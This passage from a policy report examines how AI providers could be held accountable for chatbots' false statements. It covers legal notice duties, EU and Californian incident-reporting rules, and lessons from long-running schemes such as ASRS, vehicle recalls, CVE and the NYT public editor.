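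Their proposal addresses a weakness in rules based on notice, which work only if an injured person realises what happened and complains. A tenant who was told of a false 30-day deadline and believes she missed it will never report the error. But the proposal would be difficult to enforce. A judge can compare a stated deadline with the court's rule, but would struggle to decide whether an answer about rent control represents enough viewpoints. A narrower duty to take reasonable care over checkable facts that people are likely to act on would cover the deadline and avoid most of that difficulty.

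Wachter and colleagues saw the most promising basis for the duty they propose in a German ruling on autocomplete, which held Google responsible for the search terms it suggests. Under that ruling, Google generally has to act only once it knows of a violation. The Munich court has since held that AI Overviews go well beyond autocomplete, because they answer the user's question rather than suggest search terms.

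### Incident reports to governments

Some AI laws require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but the definitions leave out most false statements. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
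- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or by judges, to report these incidents. A charity's information service probably isn't high-risk. Article 55 imposes a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. If such a model gave a wrong dose and a patient died, its provider would have to report the death. A missed tenancy appeal would not qualify unless the authorities read the third category broadly. A false accusation might qualify, because the GDPR's accuracy rule protects a fundamental right, but regulators are unlikely to want a report of every wrong date of birth.

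California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower still. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Developers therefore don't have to report an ordinary false answer under this law, even if a million people receive it.

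| Rule | Time limit | Wrong appeal deadline | False fraud accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defamation law | None fixed, but delay after notice can be evidence of fault | Not covered | Covered |
| Model US correction law | 45 days after a request | Not covered | Covered where a state has adopted it |
| GDPR, Article 16 | Without undue delay, with a reply normally within a month | Not covered | Covered |
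| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Usually 15 days after learning of the incident | Very unlikely | Possible, for a high-risk system |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not covered | Not covered |

These limits are far too slow for an urgent error such as the wrong deadline.

### When a legal notice arrives

Suppose a lawyer writes to a provider that its chatbot has called her client a convicted fraudster. The exact duties depend on the country, but the rulings so far point to these steps:

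1. Record the date and pass the letter to someone who can change the system, even if it came to the wrong address. Sending the lawyer to a form cost Google time in Munich, and the court still counted the email as notice.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff should suspend the automatic deletion of the relevant conversations and save the model version, the instructions and the disclaimer that users saw. Google could not rely on its disclaimer at the first stage of the Starbuck case because the court had no record of who had seen what.
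3. Compare the answer with the pages it cites. If none of them supports the accusation, block it the same day and ask the lawyer for court records afterwards.
4. Block the claim in all its wordings, and keep testing. In Germany, the provider should also consider signing an undertaking not to repeat it, since the disappearance of the text will not end the case.
5. Tell the people who received the accusation that it was false, and keep proof of the messages. This limits the harm and may reduce the damages.
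6. Reply in writing with the dates of each step. If the provider rejects the complaint, it should give its evidence, because it may have to show later that it looked into the matter.

The charity should do the same with a tenant's letter about a missed appeal, and forward a copy to the provider that day so that the provider can't say it never knew.

Several legal questions are still open. In Delaware, Google accepted only for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not rule on that question. Google also did not argue in that motion that Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, protects a chatbot's own answers. No court in these cases has decided whether a complaint about one invented crime counts as notice to the company of later ones. None has ordered a company to contact the people who had already read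 the falsehood.

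## Which accountability arrangements have lasted

Little in the law requires the charity's emails, notices and register, so they will continue only while someone is willing to run them. The volunteer who maintains the register may leave, or new trustees may cut the budget. Similar arrangements in other fields have run for decades, and some have outlasted the people who set them up.

A durable accountability arrangement still operates, still has users, and still changes something. If a charity updates its register every week but no other deployer downloads it, the register still operates but achieves very little.

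### Four arrangements that are still running

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. Similarly, an AI provider that corrects its own app without telling deployers leaves them unaware of the problem.

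The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA explains in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that it asked NASA to run the system because people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. A regulation in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

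NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 2.3 million reports since April 1976. It received 8,846 in February 2026, 53% of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. It says ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. But this is NASA's account of its own programme, and it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so they can't show how common a hazard is.

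NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the person who filed a report. This would suit a provider's employee who knows that managers are ignoring an error, but not a misinformed tenant, because the charity needs her address to send her the correction.

Car makers have less choice about reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) sets out what US law requires when a maker finds a safety defect. The maker must report it to the agency, write to owners within 60 days of that report and offer a free repair. If the repair isn't ready, the maker must send owners a warning first and a second letter later. A similar rule would suit an AI provider that has confirmed a false answer but hasn't yet repaired its model. Makers pay for all this and then report their progress for eight quarters and three further years.

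NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, processed 1,000 recalls in 2023, covering over 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Many owners never get the repair, even though it is free. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites NHTSA's 2021 finding that 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had been repaired. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026), using data from the firm Recall Masters, says completion rates eventually stall between 75% and 87%. Rates for individual recalls vary far more, ranging from 0% to 100% after eight quarters in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025.

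NHTSA calculates the rate in a way that an AI company could easily misuse:

completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Leaving out scrapped cars is reasonable, since nobody will drive them again. But if the charity left out the 6,000 people it can't contact, its 9,600 readers would rise from 32% of the total to 40% without anyone else reading the correction. It should publish both figures. NHTSA also can't verify manufacturers' counts of repaired and excluded vehicles, and outsiders would have the same trouble checking a provider's count of the people a correction reached.

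Recall completion rates tend to be lower when the repair isn't available promptly, and NHTSA suggests that some owners give up when the dealer can't yet make the repair. NHTSA has little data on what else affects completion rates. GAO recommended that the agency plan regular research on this question, and lists the recommendation as still open.

Software companies share a register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each disclosed flaw a unique number so that people know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit, has run it since 1999. It has grown from 321 entries that year to over 300,000 now, according to Rijo (2026) in *CVE*. The US government funds it through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. MITRE no longer assigns every number itself, and Hartman, in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, counts 453 organisations that can do so. A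 researcher who reports a flaw gets a permanent public record of the discovery.

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government funding for the CVE list of software vulnerabilities would lapse the next day. The existing list would have stayed online, but without new entries, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). After an outcry from industry, CISA extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Hartman, a senior CISA official, later called the episode "a contract administration issue" and denied that money was short, but a lapse for either reason would have kept companies from getting new CVE numbers.

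The extension lasted 11 months. CSO (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have since agreed a longer arrangement and that, according to its sources, CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) confirm that there would be no "funding cliff" in March. They also record that a board member again asked to see the contract and that MITRE's staff again could not provide it. The board therefore can't check how secure the funding is.

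A register can grow quickly while its entries become less useful. People use CVE more than ever, and *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports over 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026, about 260 a day, with AI adding to the increase. But Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, warns that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form, so a company's security tools can't automatically match them to the programs it uses.

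The Retraction Watch database has also changed funders. The journalists Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus started the Retraction Watch blog in 2010 and later built the database with help from foundation grants. In 2023 Crossref bought the database, made it free to download and agreed to pay the team to keep updating it. Publishers' fees fund Crossref, so publishers now help pay for a list of their own retractions. The arrangement depends on a contract, and people who send tips gain only a more accurate record. Researchers and reference managers rely on the data, but its effect on citations is uncertain, since authors still cite retracted papers.

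### Two that shrank or ended

The New York Times created its public editor in 2003, after learning that its reporter Jayson Blair had invented and plagiarised material. The public editor investigated readers' complaints and published the findings without needing the editors' approval. The newspaper paid the salary, and no law protected the job. In 2015 the public editor, Margaret Sullivan, called for changes after a front-page story based on anonymous sources proved wrong. A few months later, the paper tightened its rules on such sources. Her criticism may have helped, although editors had their own reasons to act.

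The New York Times abolished its public editor position in 2017, the same day it offered buyouts to newsroom staff. Its publisher argued that readers on social media had become the modern watchdog. They can spot an error, but they can't go into the newsroom and ask an editor how it happened. The Washington Post had already dropped its ombudsman in 2013.

Facebook began working with independent fact-checkers in December 2016, after criticism of the false news it carried during that year's US election. Meta paid many of them. When they rated a post as false, Facebook added a warning and showed the post to fewer people. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the programme would end in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, which they denied. Meta replaced them there with Community Notes.

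The fact-checkers made their own judgments but depended on Meta for funding. When Meta withdrew, some lost much of their income as well as their influence over what users saw. Facebook had also used their ratings to notify people who had shared a false post, so ending the ratings removed the basis for those notifications in the United States.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Legal basis | Who reports | What the reporter gains | Evidence of effect |
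|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | The FAA | Federal regulation | Pilots and other aviation workers | Confidentiality and protection from penalties | Alerts and rule changes, but no count of accidents prevented |
| Vehicle recalls | Car makers | Federal law | Makers, owners and NHTSA | Makers avoid penalties, and owners get a free repair | About two-thirds to seven-eighths of vehicles repaired |
| CVE | US government | Contract | Researchers and software companies | A permanent record and a shared number | Very wide use, uneven quality |
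| Retraction Watch database | Crossref | Contract | Its own staff, with tips from readers | A more accurate record | Wide use, uncertain effect on citations |
| New York Times public editor | The newspaper | None | Readers | An independent answer | Some changes in policy |
| Meta's US fact-checking | Meta | Contracts | Fact-checkers and users | Payment for fact-checkers | Warnings and reduced circulation, until 2025 |

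### A theory of what persists

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 policies, most of them American, that make organisations publish information, such as nutrition labels and company accounts. They call a policy sustainable if, over time, it covers more of the problem, produces more accurate information and is used more. This is a stricter test than survival, but they point out that a policy can pass it and still fail to change what people do.

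They find two reasons why such policies tend to weaken. Politicians usually adopt them after a scandal, and support fades as people forget it. The costs also fall on a few organisations, which can easily coordinate to resist, while the benefits are spread among many people who each have little reason to campaign. A policy can overcome this if some of the organisations that must publish come to benefit from it, or if its users have organised groups to defend it. It does best with both:

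| | Well-organised users | Poorly organised users |
|---|---|---|
| **Many publishers of the information benefit** | High: nutrition labels | Low: a proposed system for reporting hospital errors |
| **Few benefit** | Moderate: campaign donations | Lowest: trade union finances |

Publishing information achieves little when it is hard to use, as the union policy shows. Until 2000, an American union member who wanted to see the union's accounts had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page for a report that typically ran to well over 100 pages. The law stayed in force for decades, but few members asked for anything better. A register of AI corrections published only as a long PDF could also last while achieving little.

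The Institute of Medicine's 1999 call for hospitals to disclose serious mistakes is the closest parallel to error notices for AI. Associations of doctors and hospitals opposed publishing results for each hospital because they feared liability, embarrassment and public misunderstanding. Large employers, who pay for much American health care and would have gained from fewer mistakes, set up their own groups instead of fighting for the policy. AI companies have the same reasons to resist, and businesses that deploy their models could likewise settle for private assurances.

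But companies don't always unite against disclosure. In 2002, Coca-Cola announced that it would count executives' stock options as an expense, which lowered its reported profits. According to Fung and colleagues, this gave it an advantage with worried investors and a reason to want the same rule for its rivals. An AI provider that publishes its errors first will look worse than competitors that stay silent, so it too would benefit if all providers had to publish theirs.

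The theory fits several of the six cases. Software companies benefit from CVE's shared numbers, and CVE's users are organised enough to have raised the alarm within hours. Pilots benefit directly from ASRS's protections and have associations that defend it. The Times's readers had no organisation, and the newspaper bore the cost and embarrassment of its public editor. Meta's fact-checkers were organised, but the company came to see little benefit in them. Fung and colleagues expect policies in that position to strengthen and weaken as the politics change, which is roughly what happened at Meta.

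Vehicle recalls fit the theory less well. Manufacturers dislike them, and owners of the same faulty car model seldom know one another, although safety campaigners and lawyers speak for the owners. A legal duty and a regulator with permanent staff may have made up for the weak support. The theory also doesn't explain what nearly stopped new CVE entries in 2025. Support was strong on every side, but the register depended on one agency renewing one contract. An arrangement therefore needs funding that can't stop abruptly, as well as people who want it to continue.

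This comparison can't prove what makes arrangements last. Six well-known cases are too few, and they are easy to fit to a theory once it is known which ones ended. Fung and colleagues also studied government mandates, whereas the Times and Meta acted voluntarily. Other causes may matter more than design. Newspapers were losing advertising revenue when they cut ombudsmen, and even a well-designed post might not have survived that.

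Looking mainly at survivors can even reverse the apparent effect of legal backing. Suppose 10 of 40 schemes backed by law survive, as do four of five schemes without legal backing. Ten of the 14 survivors have a law behind them, so legal backing seems to help schemes last, even though only 25% of the schemes with it survived, compared with 80% of those without. Nobody has a full list of failed reporting schemes that would reveal such a mistake.

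A law can also make a scheme harder to improve. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role in CVE into an annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law about AI errors could avoid some of this by setting the duty to reply and the source of funding, and letting those who run the scheme decide the format of the reports.

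### What exists for AI

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, is the best-known attempt to keep a shared record of AI failures. A non-profit runs it, anyone can submit an incident, and editors build most entries from news reports. Because it doesn't depend on any one AI company, it can continue when a company loses interest. But no company has to reply to an entry, and a false statement that an AI system makes in private conversations, such as a wrong deadline, may never reach the news.

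In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed borrowing more from software security. They want a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Company programmes would accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, much as the FAA's rule protects pilots. A shared centre would pass reports to everyone affected, since the same flaw often appears in several companies' models.

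Under this proposal, each company would pay for its own programme and could close it. The shared centre would need separate funding, and without a law it couldn't force anyone to answer. It could still warn other companies if a company ignored a report.

No industry-wide scheme for factual errors appears to have been operating by December 2026, and the laws on reporting AI incidents don't cover most false statements. Full Fact's planned test of AI services would help fill the gap by measuring how often systems are wrong, but it wouldn't give misinformed people anyone to complain to.

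### Three designs for a provider

A provider that wants its corrections to outlast the current management could set up an internal team, fund an independent ombudsman or join a shared industry register.

| | Internal team | Independent ombudsman | Shared register |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays?** | The provider, from its annual budget | The provider, through a trust it can't take back | All members, through a levy |
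| **Who can compel a reply?** | Senior management | The ombudsman, under a contract | The register's operator, under membership rules |
| **If the provider loses interest?** | The team shrinks or closes | The office continues until the money runs out | The register continues, though the provider may leave |
| **Time to stop a false answer** | Hours | Weeks, by persuading the provider | It can't, but it can warn deployers |

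**An internal team**, unlike the other two, can search the logs, block a false answer the same day and message the people who received it. It also knows how the model, instructions and filters work together. But its members work for the company whose mistakes they publish, and a manager can cut their budget without announcing it. The provider can make neglect easier to notice by publishing monthly counts of reports, confirmed errors and people contacted, so that outsiders can ask why if the counts stop appearing.

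An independent ombudsman could be the outside body that hears appeals against rejected reports. The example of the Times's public editor shows that formal independence isn't enough. The contract should give the ombudsman a fixed term, access to the relevant logs and a right to a written reply within, say, 14 days.

The office's funding also has to be secure. If the office costs $2 million a year, the provider could put $10 million into a trust at the start and add $2 million every year, so the office could run for five more years if the provider stopped paying. Funding the office permanently would take about $50 million, assuming the trust can spend 4% of its value each year. Large companies can afford this. In 2019, Meta committed $130 million to a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

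A secure budget keeps the ombudsman operating but doesn't make the provider follow the ombudsman's advice. The office could cost a small provider more than its whole correction team. Having an ombudsman could also reassure the public while the provider ignores most of the findings.

**A shared register** would extend the charity's numbered list of errors to every member's products. It is the easiest of the three designs to preserve because anyone can keep a copy. During the uncertainty over CVE, the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of numbers so that it could keep identifying flaws if the system failed. A levy on members also spreads the risk of losing a payer. If a register costs $3 million a year and its largest member pays 40%, it loses $1.2 million a year if that member leaves. Capping each member's share at 10% limits that loss to at most $300,000, but the register then needs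 at least ten members.

The register can't change a model or email a tenant, and members may try to keep embarrassing errors out of it. It should therefore accept reports from outsiders and show whether the provider has answered them. It also needs staff to check entries, or competitors could fill it with false complaints. CVE's experience suggests refusing any entry that doesn't identify the product and model version in a form that software can read.

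Suppose the provider closes its internal team in 2027, and the charity then discovers another wrong deadline. If that team was the only channel for reports, the charity's report would go to an inbox that nobody reads. An ombudsman could still demand an answer, though the provider might delay. A register would list the report as "no reply after 14 days", and other deployers could add the correct deadline to their own instructions without waiting for the provider.

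A small provider should pay for an internal team first, then join a register if one exists. An ombudsman makes more sense for a provider with millions of users, because wrongly rejecting even a small share of reports would leave many people with no one else to ask.
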